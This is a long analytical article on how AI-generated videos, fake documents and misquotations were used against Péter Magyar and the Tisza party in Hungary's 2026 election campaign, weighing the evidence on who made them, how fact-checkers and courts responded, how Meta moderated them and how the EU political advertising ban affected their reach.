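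The same week, the Metropolitan Court ruled on the 600 pages after hearing testimony from Index's editor-in-chief and from András Kármán, Tisza's tax policy adviser. Magyar declared that the Fidesz campaign had "definitively collapsed". Index confirmed that the court had partly upheld Tisza's claim and ordered a correction, though a much shorter one than the party had requested. Index said it would appeal.

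The ruling eventually became final, and Index published the correction, acknowledging that the material had no connection to Tisza and that nobody could draw conclusions from it about the party's tax policy. This admission is better evidence than anything Magyar posted because it went against Index's own interests. Daily News Hungary, citing the news site 24.hu, also reported that the court had noted that the material lacked official markings and contained mistakes about Tisza's internal structure.

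However, the correction came too late to inform voters, as Magyar had already won the election and was waiting to take office. He complained that Index had printed it in small type at the bottom of the page after giving the original story days of front-page coverage. Index had to pay 500,000 forints (about €1,370) in legal costs, which is unlikely to deter a large publisher.

The rulings settled only whether the documents were Tisza's, not who wrote them or whether some people in the party privately wanted higher taxes on the rich. More than a thousand experts helped compile Tisza's real 240-page programme. It promised lower taxes for poorer people, which Daily News Hungary put in the headline of its article, *Less taxes for the less fortunate, leaving Russian energy*.

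### From Index to the letterbox

The tax story had spread well beyond Index by the time the site published its correction. In September 2025 the public broadcaster's news showed part of a NEM video in which a reporter interviews someone about Tisza's supposed tax increase. AI had generated the reporter, the interviewee and the setting, and Telex noted that the programme did not tell viewers this.

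The government put the story in its national consultation questionnaire. Magyar said this spread the forgery at a cost of billions of forints. The document he meant was probably the summer memo, which came out before the consultation.

The pro-government tabloid Bors then produced a special edition on the "Tisza package" to be delivered free to more than four million households. The Budapest Metropolitan Court banned its distribution, in print and online, with an interim injunction that applied even if the publisher appealed. The court reasoned that the tax plans in Bors differed fundamentally from the documents Tisza had released, so the publisher should have known the plans it printed were misleading. It also held that press freedom could not justify the harm that distribution on this scale would do to the party.

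Bors refused to comply with the injunction, which its editors and its owner, Mediaworks, called an unprecedented attack on free speech, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian tabloid defies court ruling over Tisza Party misinformation*. They objected that the judge had decided within half a day without properly examining the content, and that the distribution company had not received a formal ban. Pro-government figures also said that the judge's name and address matched an entry in leaked user data from Tisza's app, but they gave no evidence that the judge was connected to the party.

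The complaint about speed deserves some sympathy, since a court should have very good reasons for blocking a newspaper. But a ruling that came after the paper was delivered would have been useless. EDMO reported that the edition went out despite the ruling.

A pensioner could therefore have come across the same accusation on a news site, on television, in a government questionnaire, in a video of Magyar and in a free newspaper. Much of the coverage of the tax claims could be traced to two documents that had nothing to do with Tisza, but with so many sources repeating the accusation, it would have been natural to believe it. The story was already circulating on paper when the AI videos added faces and voices to it.

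### Who made the fakes

Fidesz is clearly responsible for the two October videos, because its parliamentary group and its campaign chief, Balázs Orbán, published them under their own names. It has not been established who generated them. Magyar accused Balázs Orbán of both creating and publishing the lectern video, but only the publishing is established. That is enough to hold him politically responsible, since a campaign chief is accountable for what he posts.

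The case against Fidesz is weaker for the 600-page document, which Index published and Orbán campaigned on. Nobody has shown that Fidesz commissioned it or knew in advance that it was false.

Other fakes targeted Magyar but have no established link to Fidesz. On 24 March 2026, an X account called SprinterPress posted a clip in which he supposedly called Donald Trump "a senile grandpa". The clip carried the Euronews logo and showed real footage from a rally, but the audio was not the original. Malashenko (2026) reported in the Lead Stories fact-check *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'* that the full recording of the event contained no such remark.

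TASS's *Analysis shows active use of AI-generated content for voter manipulation in Hungary* (2026) quotes a fact-checking network as saying that a female voice read the invented quotes over footage of a speech from 22 March, and that the post linked to a counterfeit website registered on 20 March. If the dates are right, the website was set up two days before Magyar gave the speech. TASS is Russia's state news agency, and Russia was suspected of involvement in the campaign's disinformation, so its account needs caution where no other source confirms it.

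On 7 April, five days before the vote, another X account posted a fake Sky News report that Magyar was withdrawing from the election. Payne (2026), also at Lead Stories, found in *FAKE Sky News Report Falsely Claims Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyar* that the channel had not reported this. A similar deepfake appeared shortly before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, showing the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She won with 63 percent.

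Anyone who wanted Orbán to stay in power had a motive to make these clips, including people outside Hungary, so their possible benefit to Fidesz does not show that it was responsible. EDMO reported that the Gnida Project attributed one AI image, of Magyar in dirty trousers, to the Russian group Storm-1516. The Facebook page that promoted the image also advertised a false story about conscription from a website that imitated Tisza's.

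Often there is no named suspect. In *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, Lee and Roache (2026) of the monitoring company NewsGuard identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos, some with talking animals that criticised Magyar. The accounts' politics were obvious, but this does not establish who owned them.

Lakmusz also did not know for sure who ran the anonymous page Not our war, but it called the page's ties to Fidesz obvious, partly because Fidesz's youth organisation, Fidelitas, was campaigning under the same slogan. That alone would not prove much, since a slogan is easy to copy. The page's advertising is stronger evidence. From February it targeted only five towns in the constituency of Bence Tuzson, the justice minister, which a foreign operation trying to swing a national election would have had little reason to do.

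## Invented scenes of Magyar as a servant, a madman and a threat to families

Most of the AI videos about Magyar were openly fictional. They showed him taking orders from Ursula von der Leyen, muttering in a straitjacket or cutting through a border fence. The fact-checkers at Lakmusz generally did not check them. EFCSN (2026), a European fact-checking network that includes Lakmusz, explained why in a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. It said that most of the AI content Lakmusz came across was easy to recognise, because it looked unrealistic or the scene was clearly fictional, so fact-checking it would only have meant stating the obvious.

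These videos got far more plays than the October fakes. A cartoon that NEM published that month had more than fifty times as many plays as the lectern video.

| Date | Scene | Publisher | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Magyar cuts the border fence | Máté Kocsis | Not reported |
| 10 October 2025 | Cartoon attacking Tisza | NEM | 28 million |
| 11 October 2025 | Zelensky presents Tisza's app | Viktor Orbán | 1.2 million |
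| 17 October 2025 | Magyar in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
| 6 November 2025 | Zelensky tracks the app's users | NEM | 10 million |
| 28 November 2025 | Von der Leyen directs Magyar from the passenger seat | NEM | 9.2 million |
| Late December 2025 | A Tisza Santa Claus brings harmful gifts | NEM | 17 million |
| 4 February 2026 | Von der Leyen instructs Magyar by telephone | Viktor Orbán | 1.8 million |
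| 4 February 2026 | The same telephone video | NEM | 3.7 million |

The play counts come from Demény and colleagues. Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters, so the cartoon's total must include many repeat plays. NEM's six videos had about 75 million plays in total, compared with 3 million for the two on Orbán's page. NEM paid to promote its videos, so the gap is poor evidence that people preferred them.

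### The servant

In the video of 28 November, Magyar drives a car while von der Leyen, in the passenger seat, tells him to steer towards war, Brussels and tax increases. Demény and colleagues treat the video as part of the campaign for the government's national consultation, which had already presented Magyar as von der Leyen's puppet. If they are right, a nominally independent group was making videos for a government campaign.

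The telephone video followed in February, when Fidesz was campaigning online and on the street with the slogan "He cannot say no to them". In the video, von der Leyen calls Magyar on a red landline and tells him, in Hungarian, to send financial support to Ukraine. Magyar answers that "first the election must be won, then everything is possible", and a narrator concludes that Péter cannot say no to them. Daily News Hungary compared the scene's heavy rain and lightning to the film *Sin City*.

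Magyar's answer in the video is about money for Ukraine, but it closely resembles the remark about income tax that Magyar Nemzet had attributed to Zoltán Tarr the previous summer. People who had followed the tax story in the pro-government press could have recognised the line and taken the scene as a dramatisation of something Tisza had admitted.

Orbán posted the video on 4 February, and NEM followed a few hours later. The OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the video had more than 1.5 million views by 6 February. Most of the plays on Orbán's page therefore probably came in the first two days. The entry also reports that the European Commission criticised the misleading use of AI and urged Orbán to respect fair political communication.

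The entry calls the video a deepfake, a loose use of the term. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Influence*, the English version of their study, that the video does not aim to look realistic.

Magyar called Orbán a "petty fraudster", announced legal proceedings and asked his supporters to report the post to Meta. He also suggested that Orbán record the "original version", with Vladimir Putin on the line. Activists later turned the comic against Orbán in the same way, by putting his face on the cover.

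Orbán made the accusation himself too. DW quoted him as saying that the oil business, the banking world and the Brussels elite were preparing to form a government in Hungary, and that they "need someone in Hungary who will never say no to Brussels' demands." This is probably also why the comic's cover shows Magyar confessing to serving oil companies.

### Zelensky and the Tisza app

Two videos used the same theme to attack Tisza Világ ("Tisza World"), the party's mobile app. They are harder to judge than the telephone scene because the app's users really had lost their data.

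Fidesz began attacking the Tisza party's app in September 2025. On 6 October, Index reported that data on about 20,000 users had leaked and that Ukrainians might have helped develop the app, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Questions Arise Over Ukrainian Role in Development of Tisza Party App* (2025). Tisza replied two days later that Hungarian experts had built the app and that the party had not commissioned any Ukrainian company or individual. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hungarian PM* (2025) names the company in Index's report as PettersonApps and puts the number of users at 18,000.

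On 10 October, Orbán said that Ukrainian intelligence had infiltrated Hungary through Tisza. He said that Hungarians used to say "The Russians are in the pantry" but now had to say "The Ukrainians are in your smartphone". The AI video appeared on his Facebook page the next day with the text "Tiszafon. Made in Ukraine." In it, Zelensky presents the app like a salesman and promises that it is "fast, smart, and all your data is safe with me in Kyiv".

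A much larger leak followed in late October, when somebody published about 200,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses, according to *TISZA Világ Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a website that tracks stolen data. Átlátszó found that the database also held logs from a data-processing algorithm inside the app, which makes Tisza's initial claim that the data came from elsewhere hard to defend. Tisza later reported a data protection incident to the authorities, according to Népszava's *Gyanúsítottként hallgatták ki Tuzson Bence korábbi államtitkárát* (2026).

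Orbán ordered an investigation, saying the data had ended up in Ukrainian hands, and the police opened a case against unknown perpetrators, according to XpatLoop's *Tisza Data Leak 'One of the Biggest Scandals'* (2025). On 6 November, NEM released its own video, in which Zelensky tracks the app's users live.

Zelensky's role was invented. Descriptions of the leaked database include contact details and logs but no live locations, and nobody has shown that the Ukrainian government had the data. The government side's best argument concerned the app's developer. The Budapest Times reported that the Sovereignty Protection Office, a state agency, called on Magyar to explain how Tisza had become connected with PettersonApps and a man named Miroslav Tokar. The question was reasonable, since the addresses of Tisza's supporters had just leaked. But even if a Ukrainian company had written the whole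 app, that would not show that it had passed the data to Zelensky.

Magyar blamed Russian hackers and claimed that Orbán's team had used foreign secret services to break into the app, but Daily News Hungary noted that no evidence for this had emerged either.

A year later, the police had still not identified a suspect in the leak, according to Portfolio's *Egy éve nyomoznak a Tisza Világ adatszivárgás-ügyben, de gyanúsított továbbra sincs* (2026). By early September 2026, Hungary's data protection authority had heard nine witnesses and was still waiting for written testimony from three more, according to Zoltai's *Kilenc tanút már meghallgatott a NAIH a Tisza Világ ügyében* (2026).

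The harm to users that investigators have since pursued happened inside Hungary. An unknown person used the leaked data to make an interactive map showing the names and addresses of people linked to Tisza. In May 2026 the data protection authority fined Mediaworks, the pro-government publisher, €140,500 over its coverage of the map, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The police have also questioned Tamás Pilz, a former state secretary in Bence Tuzson's justice ministry, on suspicion of misusing personal data. Népszava reports that investigators believe he approved the dismissal of ministry staff who had downloaded the app. If this unproven allegation is true, app users had reason to fear their own government.

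### The madman

NEM's video of 17 October, released four days after the cardboard clip, shows Magyar sitting in a straitjacket in a psychiatric isolation room, muttering incoherently. Demény and colleagues treat both videos as part of a story that portrays Magyar as delusional, aggressive and a compulsive liar.

Suggestions that Magyar was mad also appeared without AI. On 10 October, World Mental Health Day, the website Mandiner ran a headline saying that Magyar had received greetings for the occasion. According to Telex, the television excerpt that Gergely Gulyás posted began with the presenter's opinion that Magyar had lost his mind. The AI clip of Magyar raging then illustrated that opinion.

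On 4 November a Facebook page posted another such clip, eight seconds long, of an angry Magyar grimacing and gesticulating. EFCSN identified the publisher as István Szakács, an influencer associated with Megafon. The caption said the video showed why Magyar had been "raging" when he walked out of a television interview in 2024. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), he was complaining about automated campaign calls, but EFCSN says the clip referred to the leak from the Tisza app.

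The clip had more than 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, including more than 1,400 laughing faces. Viewers who laughed may have taken it as a joke, or they may have believed that Magyar was really losing his temper and laughed at him. EFCSN considered the clip a borderline case, with realistic but exaggerated pictures and a voice unlike Magyar's.

Few people could have mistaken the straitjacket video for real footage, since a party leader locked in a psychiatric ward would have been the country's main news story. The video had about 30 times as many plays as the cardboard clip.

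### The threat to families

In NEM's Christmas film, a "Tisza Santa Claus" leaves presents under a family's tree, and each generation gets something that will hurt it. Demény and colleagues list it among the videos about Tisza's alleged plans for pensions, taxes and conscription. Fidesz had been making these accusations all autumn, and the film presented them without a document or quotation that anyone could check.

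The cartoon of 10 October belongs to the same group. It was played more than any other video in the study, but Demény and colleagues do not describe its plot. They suggest that its unusual style contributed to its success, along with the advertising. Telex had observed in the summer that Fidesz's most successful AI content was light-hearted and made fun of Magyar. The cartoon's viewing figures are consistent with this, but NEM also advertised its grimmer videos, and nobody has separated the effect of the style from that of the advertising.

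Máté Kocsis's clip about migration shows Magyar cutting the border fence. Telex compared it to billboards from the 2018 election campaign, which claimed that the opposition leaders would tear down the fence together. Fidesz was reusing the accusation against Magyar, who had been on its side in 2018, when he still worked for the government.

NEM had also shown Magyar waving a Pride flag with the opposition politicians Klára Dobrev and Gergely Karácsony. Its conscription film showed a much more literal threat to families, with Magyar helping to take a young man from his home.

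### Orbán's caption

Orbán's caption above the telephone video described the scene as only AI's work "for now", and warned that it "could become reality" after 12 April if voters made a bad decision.

In the first half, Orbán honestly discloses that the pictures are artificial, and more prominently than the small tag on Balázs Orbán's video does. He then insists that their content may turn out to be true, and the words "for now" even make it sound as if the pictures are only temporarily artificial.

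It is also unclear which part of the video could become reality. The red telephone and von der Leyen's Hungarian are plainly invented, so the prediction must be that she would ask Magyar for money for Ukraine and he would pay. Orbán says only that this *could* happen, which is nearly impossible to disprove because almost any government could decide to send money to Ukraine. The video's narrator makes a much stronger claim, that Magyar *cannot* say no. Viewers are likely to remember the stronger claim, but Orbán's defenders can answer critics by saying he only warned of a possibility.

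Voters could not test either claim before they voted. The video's only evidence for Magyar's obedience is a conversation that its makers wrote. It mentions neither Tisza's programme nor how the party's members voted in the European Parliament, both of which voters could have checked.

### Satire, forecast or deception

There is a respectable case for leaving videos like these alone. Satirists routinely invent humiliating scenes. Orbán disclosed the use of AI, and most viewers would have recognised it anyway from the lightning and the red telephone. Meta made a similar argument about the clip of the angry Magyar. According to the Oversight Board, Meta thought the clip "seems intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to seriously deceive the public.

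A ban on invented scenes would also affect Fidesz's critics. Telex mentions Éájország, a YouTube channel that makes satirical videos about the governing party. It had no advertising campaign worth a hundred million forints and no senior politicians behind it. That is a good reason to worry more about NEM, but a joke paid for by a rich organisation can still be satire.

The defence that the telephone video was a forecast also has some merit, since parties constantly predict what their opponents would do in office. Tisza sits in the same European political group as von der Leyen's party, and a voter could fairly wonder how often Magyar would oppose her. If Orbán had only made that prediction in a speech, few people would have called it disinformation.

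The forecast defence fits the videos of the telephone call, the Christmas presents and perhaps the fence, but it does not fit all the videos. In NEM's app video, Zelensky already has the data and is following the users. The straitjacket video likewise portrays Magyar as already mad.

In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, written after the vote, Krekó, Demény and colleagues propose using intent to deceive to distinguish deepfakes from everyday campaign uses of AI, where truth and falsehood matter less. The deepfakes they describe target opponents without their consent and aim to mislead voters about those opponents' statements, goals and programmes. They admit that intent can be hard to establish.

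The telephone video shows how hard it is to establish an intent to deceive. Its makers plainly wanted people to believe that Magyar would take orders from Brussels, though not that the call had taken place. Whether they meant to deceive depends on whether Fidesz itself believed he would take such orders, and fact-checkers can't find that out from the video.

WITNESS (2026), which helps analyse suspected deepfakes in elections around the world, told the Oversight Board that the synthetic formats used in Hungary shaped perceptions even among people who recognised them as synthetic. Its Hungarian example is a Fidesz war film that disclosed the use of AI. The film shows that a party can admit to using AI and still spread its message, but not that the message changed anyone's mind.

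Demény and colleagues have somewhat better support, citing work by Clark and Lewandowsky on how deepfake videos continue to influence people despite warnings that they are fake. This effect is plausible for the lectern video, which looked like a real speech. It may be weaker for a thunderstorm and a red telephone, which give the viewer no apparent event to remember as real.

The app videos are arguably the most deceptive, even though nobody would think that Zelensky had really recorded an advertisement for Tisza. The leak was real and frightening, and people whose addresses were online had good reason to wonder who was looking at them. The videos suggested, without evidence, that Kyiv had the data. A viewer could recognise the videos as AI-generated and still believe this, because spotting a fake Zelensky does not reveal where the data went.

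Demény and colleagues call the straitjacket video dehumanising, and the word is defensible. The telephone video shows Magyar as a politician making a bad choice, and his supporters can argue that he would choose differently. In the isolation room he has no policy and no intelligible words, which leaves them nothing to dispute. Calling an opponent mad is an old insult, and a cartoonist could have drawn the same scene, but the video is crueller than most political cartoons because it uses Magyar's own face and makes a psychiatric patient's distress the joke.

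## War and conscription films

The war in Ukraine had also dominated Fidesz's 2022 and 2024 election campaigns. According to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), the party promised "peace" in the first, attacked the "Brussels elite" in the second, and by 2026 had made Ukraine its main target. Fidesz and its allies could also now use AI video to show voters Hungarian soldiers dying in the war, although Hungary was not fighting in it.

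### The coffins of June 2025

On 16 June 2025, Orbán posted an AI-generated video on Facebook that showed bombed-out buildings, bloody battlefields and rows of coffins. It promoted a "no" vote in Voks2025, the government's non-binding poll on Ukraine's EU membership. The caption read, "We don't want our children coming home in coffins. Vote no", and the post did not disclose the use of AI, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government takes anti-Ukraine fearmongering to new heights*.

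The video opened with a real recording of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a former chief of the Hungarian general staff who had become Tisza's defence expert. He seemed to say that if Ukraine belonged to the EU or NATO, "it would be right for our forces to go there". Daily News Hungary's *Orbán targets Ukraine’s EU bid with shocking AI video* traced the words to an interview from six months earlier and found that the video cut him off mid-sentence, before he added that without membership, sending troops "could be a casus belli for Russia". Ukraine belonged to neither organisation, so the full sentence was closer to a warning against sending troops.

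Telex describes a clip in the Warriors' Club group in which Orbán speaks over pictures of Hungarian soldiers, some dead and some bleeding from the head. This may be the same video or another version of it.

The government defended the group's other war video of that summer, an invented scene in which Ukrainian soldiers take a man from his family and beat him to death. The government's information centre told Telex that it was "glad" somebody had made the video. It justified the video by saying that a Hungarian man, József Sebestyén, had been killed in Ukraine during forced conscription and that Hungary had a duty to commemorate him.

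### The conscription film

In that video, Ukrainians force a man into the army. In a film that NEM published on 31 October 2025, the Hungarian politicians Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi do so instead, breaking into a young couple's home and taking the man away to be a soldier. According to Demény and colleagues, 30 versions of a paid advertisement helped the film reach 10 million plays.

Alongside the obviously fictional break-in, NEM's film included a real clip in which Ruszin-Szendi appeared to say that "we should reintroduce mandatory military service". The clip omitted the first half of his sentence, and he had in fact said that the situation in Hungary did not warrant bringing back conscription. Fidesz's youth organisation, Fidelitas, had already used the clip to launch a petition against conscription on 13 October.

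Lakmusz exposed the cut on 15 October, more than two weeks before NEM released its film. The government later printed the same misquotation in a pamphlet for pensioners, according to EDMO.

The clip makes this film more deceptive than the straitjacket video. Viewers could recognise the break-in as AI-generated and still believe that Tisza's defence expert had called for conscription, because they had seen and heard him say it. Spotting the fake part might even make the real recording look more trustworthy.

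Ruszin-Szendi's full sentence left open what he would want if the situation got worse, and a journalist could reasonably have asked him. Magyar claimed in February that Fidesz politicians were the ones who wanted to bring conscription back. Lakmusz found this inaccurate too. Some of them had expressed views on the subject, but nobody had started an initiative. Magyar was probably relying on a remark Orbán made 25 years earlier, before Hungary abolished conscription.

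### The execution film

Fidesz's Budapest branch posted the campaign's most notorious film, a 33-second video, on Facebook on 18 February 2026, and the national party followed the next day. In June 2025, the branch's leader, Alexandra Szentkirályi, had posted a video of a tied-up man in a car boot to warn of human trafficking and organ trading if Ukraine joined the EU.

Bos describes the film in *Hungarian Opposition Slams War Execution Video As Orbán Campaign Escalates*. It opens with soldiers flying towards the front in a helicopter. At home, a little girl asks, "Mom, when is Dad coming home?" Her mother, slicing mushrooms in the kitchen, answers "Soon", and a tear runs down her face. The father, in Hungarian uniform, then kneels blindfolded in the mud and rain beside three other soldiers, and an officer shoots him. A narrator says, "Let's not allow others to decide the fate of our families",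 gives the date of the election and calls Fidesz the safe choice.

Some accounts date the film to January. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) gives 18 January, probably by mistake for 18 February. Demény and colleagues and a protest statement from February both give the February date, and the first news reports and political reactions came on 19 February.

By 10 March, the execution film had 700,000 plays on the Budapest branch's post and 818,000 on the party's. The combined total was less than a sixth of the plays of NEM's conscription film. News coverage therefore contributed a lot to the execution film's reputation, and it also reached people who had never opened Fidesz's Facebook pages.

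Neither Magyar nor any other real person appears in the film, so it is not a deepfake. Demény and colleagues call it fully realistic, while EDMO considers it easy to recognise as AI. Both descriptions can be right, because the faces and the rain may look real, but Hungarian adults knew that the country was not at war.

### From Manfred Weber to the firing squad

The dialogue and narration that Bos quotes mention neither Magyar nor Ukraine. The political argument depended on the text that Fidesz posted with the film. Demény and colleagues set out the reasoning of the film and its text as a chain:

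1. Magyar has made a deal with Manfred Weber.
2. Brussels wants to send troops to the war and is preparing to escalate it.
3. Magyar cannot say no to the EU.
4. If Tisza wins, he will therefore send Hungarian soldiers to fight and die in Ukraine.
5. Fidesz will not allow this, so it is the safe choice.

The claim of a deal with Weber has the least support. Tisza belongs to his group in the European Parliament, but membership does not commit a party to sending soldiers. In March, several Fidesz politicians announced that Weber had "admitted" to fighting on the front line for Ukraine alongside Magyar. EDMO reports that they had combined two parts of a speech. Weber said that the EU was on Ukraine's side, and later mentioned Magyar in connection with his group's fight against right-wing populism and extremism.

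The claim about troops was based on real offers by some NATO members to send peacekeepers to Ukraine if the two sides reached a peace agreement. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, was referring to these offers when he said "Troops on the ground, jets in the air, ships on the Black Sea" in a speech. The Hungarian foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, joined this quote to a sentence from another part of the speech, which made it sound as if NATO would send forces immediately. Lakmusz published its correction on 16 February, two days before the execution film appeared.

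Joining a peacekeeping mission would be very different from sending Hungarians into the current war. Peacekeepers can still be drawn into fighting if a truce collapses, so a worried voter could fairly have asked Magyar whether Hungary would take part. Analysts cited in Daily News Hungary's *Orbán’s Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video* pointed out that none of the EU countries the Hungarian government called "pro-war" had sent troops to Ukraine.

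The idea that Magyar could not refuse also misrepresents how the EU works. An EU military mission needs the unanimous agreement of member governments, and each government decides whether to contribute soldiers, so a Tisza government could have vetoed a mission or stayed out of it. Tisza said it wanted peace and would send neither weapons nor troops to Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026).

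Tisza's statement doesn't prove what it would have done in office, since parties break promises. But Fidesz needed evidence that Tisza was lying, and its best-known evidence was the two shortened quotations from Ruszin-Szendi, neither of which supported the accusation when heard in full.

The prediction that Magyar would send soldiers to die assumes both that Brussels would demand troops and that he would obey. The film contains no argument for either assumption. Nobody disputed that war kills fathers and leaves children waiting, which is what the film shows.

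Fidesz's promise to keep Hungary out of the war was believable, because Orbán had not sent troops in four years of fighting. But the governments he called pro-war had not sent any either, so his record was weak evidence that only Fidesz could keep Hungarian soldiers at home.

The caption also went further than Orbán's caption for the telephone video two weeks earlier, which said the scene "could become reality" after a bad decision by voters. The Budapest branch wrote that the execution was "only a nightmare now" but that "Brussels is preparing to make it a reality". This claim about what EU institutions were already doing needed evidence in a way that Orbán's vaguer warning did not.

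### Condemnation and defence

Magyar called the film "sickening, unforgivable and deeply outrageous" on 19 February, and also called it "soulless manipulation". He demanded that Fidesz remove it and apologise to the public. He told Orbán that anyone who failed to condemn such methods shared responsibility for them. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, called it "primitive, lying, intimidating propaganda" and said that Fidesz deserved an even bigger defeat than the polls predicted.

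Gergely Gulyás, the minister in charge of Orbán's office, defended the film at a government briefing. He said the war in Ukraine was killing or seriously injuring more than a thousand people every day, and added, "What we see is the reality of the war."

Gulyás's answer is a reasonable defence of the film's violence, since a film about war that left out death would also be misleading, and peace campaigners have often used shocking pictures. But critics also objected to the accusation that a Hungarian opposition party would send people to fight in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and casualty figures from that war are not evidence for it. The government's information centre had defended the beating video in much the same way the previous summer. Veridica's *The Russian Playbook* reports that other defenders argued such films showed a plausible future. That argument does address the accusation,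 but it brings back all the problems with the chain.

In January, the Hungarian Child Rights Coalition asked the parties not to use frightening or violent campaign material. On 27 February, it wrote in its *Statement Regarding intimidating political campaigns that violate children's fundamental rights* (2026) that the film could make children anxious and cause lasting fear, and it called on Hungary's commissioner for fundamental rights to speak out. More than twenty organisations supported the statement, including UNICEF Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee.

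The coalition also argued that using an AI-generated child in a campaign objectifies children just as using a real one does. This is debatable, since no real girl had to act out her father's death. The coalition's concern about young viewers is stronger, because a six-year-old who sees the film on a parent's phone may not know that the soldier is fictional or that Hungary is at peace. The coalition gave no figures for how many children had seen the film, and such figures would be hard to get.

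### The label and Meta's response

Reuters confirmed that the film's makers used Google's AI models. Gulyás did not deny the use of AI, but he does not seem to have volunteered it.

It is less clear whether Fidesz told viewers that the execution film was AI-generated. EDMO says the film had no label, but it may be the war film in which the BBC found a written notice. Both accounts could be true if EDMO counts only formal labels. It may do so, since it also describes the telephone video as unlabelled even though Orbán's caption mentioned AI.

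Meta apparently took no action against the film. Demény and colleagues found both posts still up when they recorded the play counts on 10 March, and they reported no action against either. A Meta spokesperson told Euronews (2026) in April that the company had not removed any of the prime minister's posts, but this referred to Orbán's own accounts, not the party's pages.

Meta did not publish its reasons for leaving the film up, but it did explain its decision on the November 2025 clip of an angry Magyar, which 209 users had reported. According to the Oversight Board's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált videó egy magyar politikusról* (2026), Meta said the clip would not have qualified for an AI label, partly because the page had posted it long before a critical event such as the April election. Meta also thought the clip was meant to be funny. Neither reason fits the execution film well,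 because Fidesz posted it less than eight weeks before the vote and it was clearly not meant as comedy.

Meta did take down some other AI material. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes three Facebook pages with unlabelled AI videos of political figures. Meta removed two of the pages, although its stated policy was to label such videos, and apparently did nothing about the third.

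### The films on "Not our war"

Very similar films were already circulating on the anonymous Facebook page "Not our war". The page posted its first video on 3 January 2026 and had posted 15 by 20 February, three of them repeats. All twelve different films are AI-generated and set to sad or dramatic music. In most of them, a Hungarian soldier dies or is wounded, leaving behind somebody who loves him.

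One film begins with a wedding. As the ring goes on, it cuts to the husband at the front, where he sets off a hand grenade and dies. His widow then mourns in the church where they married. In another, a pregnant woman is at a medical check-up with her partner while a television shows scenes of war. Soldiers take him away, and she later visits his grave with their baby. A third follows a boy from his school graduation to the army, where a drone kills him. His grave has the same white roses he received at the graduation.

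The page had only 338 followers, but the 15 posts had 793,500 plays by 20 February because its owners paid for advertisements aimed mainly at one constituency.

Unlike Fidesz's film, these films don't name a party. They don't mention Weber, Brussels or Magyar, or say outright that the soldiers are fighting in Ukraine. Someone who saw only the wedding film could take it for a general appeal against war. Its political meaning came from the rest of the campaign, in which Fidesz told voters every day who would send Hungarians to the front.

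Lakmusz found that both the page and Fidesz's film show blindfolded soldiers being shot and a child waiting for or mourning a father. A later film on the page, about a disabled soldier coming home, also ended with the party's slogan, "War takes everything away. Let's not take any risks!"

Most of the page's films came out before Fidesz's, so their makers cannot simply have been copying the party. The same people may have made both, or Fidesz's team may have seen the page and borrowed from it. Two teams may also have separately asked an AI model for a sad film about a soldier's family and got similar results. That could explain the waiting child but not the shared slogan, which somebody must have copied or been given.

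The page has no official connection to Fidesz, but two of the party's politicians were among its visible followers. István Mohácsy, the president of Fidelitas, was touring the country with a "Not our war" stand. Marianna Márky, a county councillor who helped with Bence Tuzson's campaign, shared the page's first video and commented under it three times. This shows that people in Fidesz knew about the page early and liked it, but any supporter could have done the same without knowing who ran it.

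## How the videos reached millions despite an advertising ban

Meta and Google had already stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU when Not our war started advertising on 16 January 2026. NEM had been promoting its AI films on Facebook under the same ban since October.

### Why Meta and Google stopped

A new EU regulation, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, requires platforms to label political advertisements and disclose the sponsor, the amount paid, the targeting and the election or issue concerned, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*. EU law did not forbid political advertising, but both companies chose to stop selling it rather than comply with the new rules.

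Google announced its decision in November 2024. Kroeber-Riel (2024), Google's vice president for government affairs in Europe, wrote in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the company was withdrawing because the regulation defined political advertising so broadly that it would be difficult to identify reliably at scale, and because there was no consistent data on local and regional elections across all 27 countries. Google completed its withdrawal on 22 September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October.

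Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) described "an impossible choice" between offering a product that did not work for advertisers and offering none. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the choice could not have been impossible, since Meta made it.

Meta and Google still faced the problem that Kroeber-Riel described after they stopped selling political advertisements, because a platform that refuses these advertisements has to recognise them just as reliably as one that labels them. Both companies often did this badly in Hungary.

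The ban covered only paid promotion. Politicians could still post for free, so Fidesz could keep all the videos on its pages, but it could no longer openly pay to show them to people who didn't follow those pages.

### What Fidesz lost

Fidesz had more to lose from the advertising ban than any other party in Hungary. In the first nine months of 2025, its politicians, government agencies, pro-government media and proxy organisations spent €9.2 million on political advertisements on Google and Meta, 87 percent of all such spending in the country, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). Proxy organisations, which include NEM, accounted for about €3.1 million of the €9.2 million, according to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*.

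Tisza depended much less on paid promotion. Its candidates had fewer followers than Fidesz's, but their posts attracted twice as many reactions.

Fidesz tried to make up the difference with its supporters. The Warriors' Club had around 60,000 members in its private Facebook group, but Political Capital found that it and the Digital Civic Circles increased the reach of Fidesz's content only modestly. Fidesz politicians also posted more often and published many more short videos. Telex's journalists uncovered around 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts.

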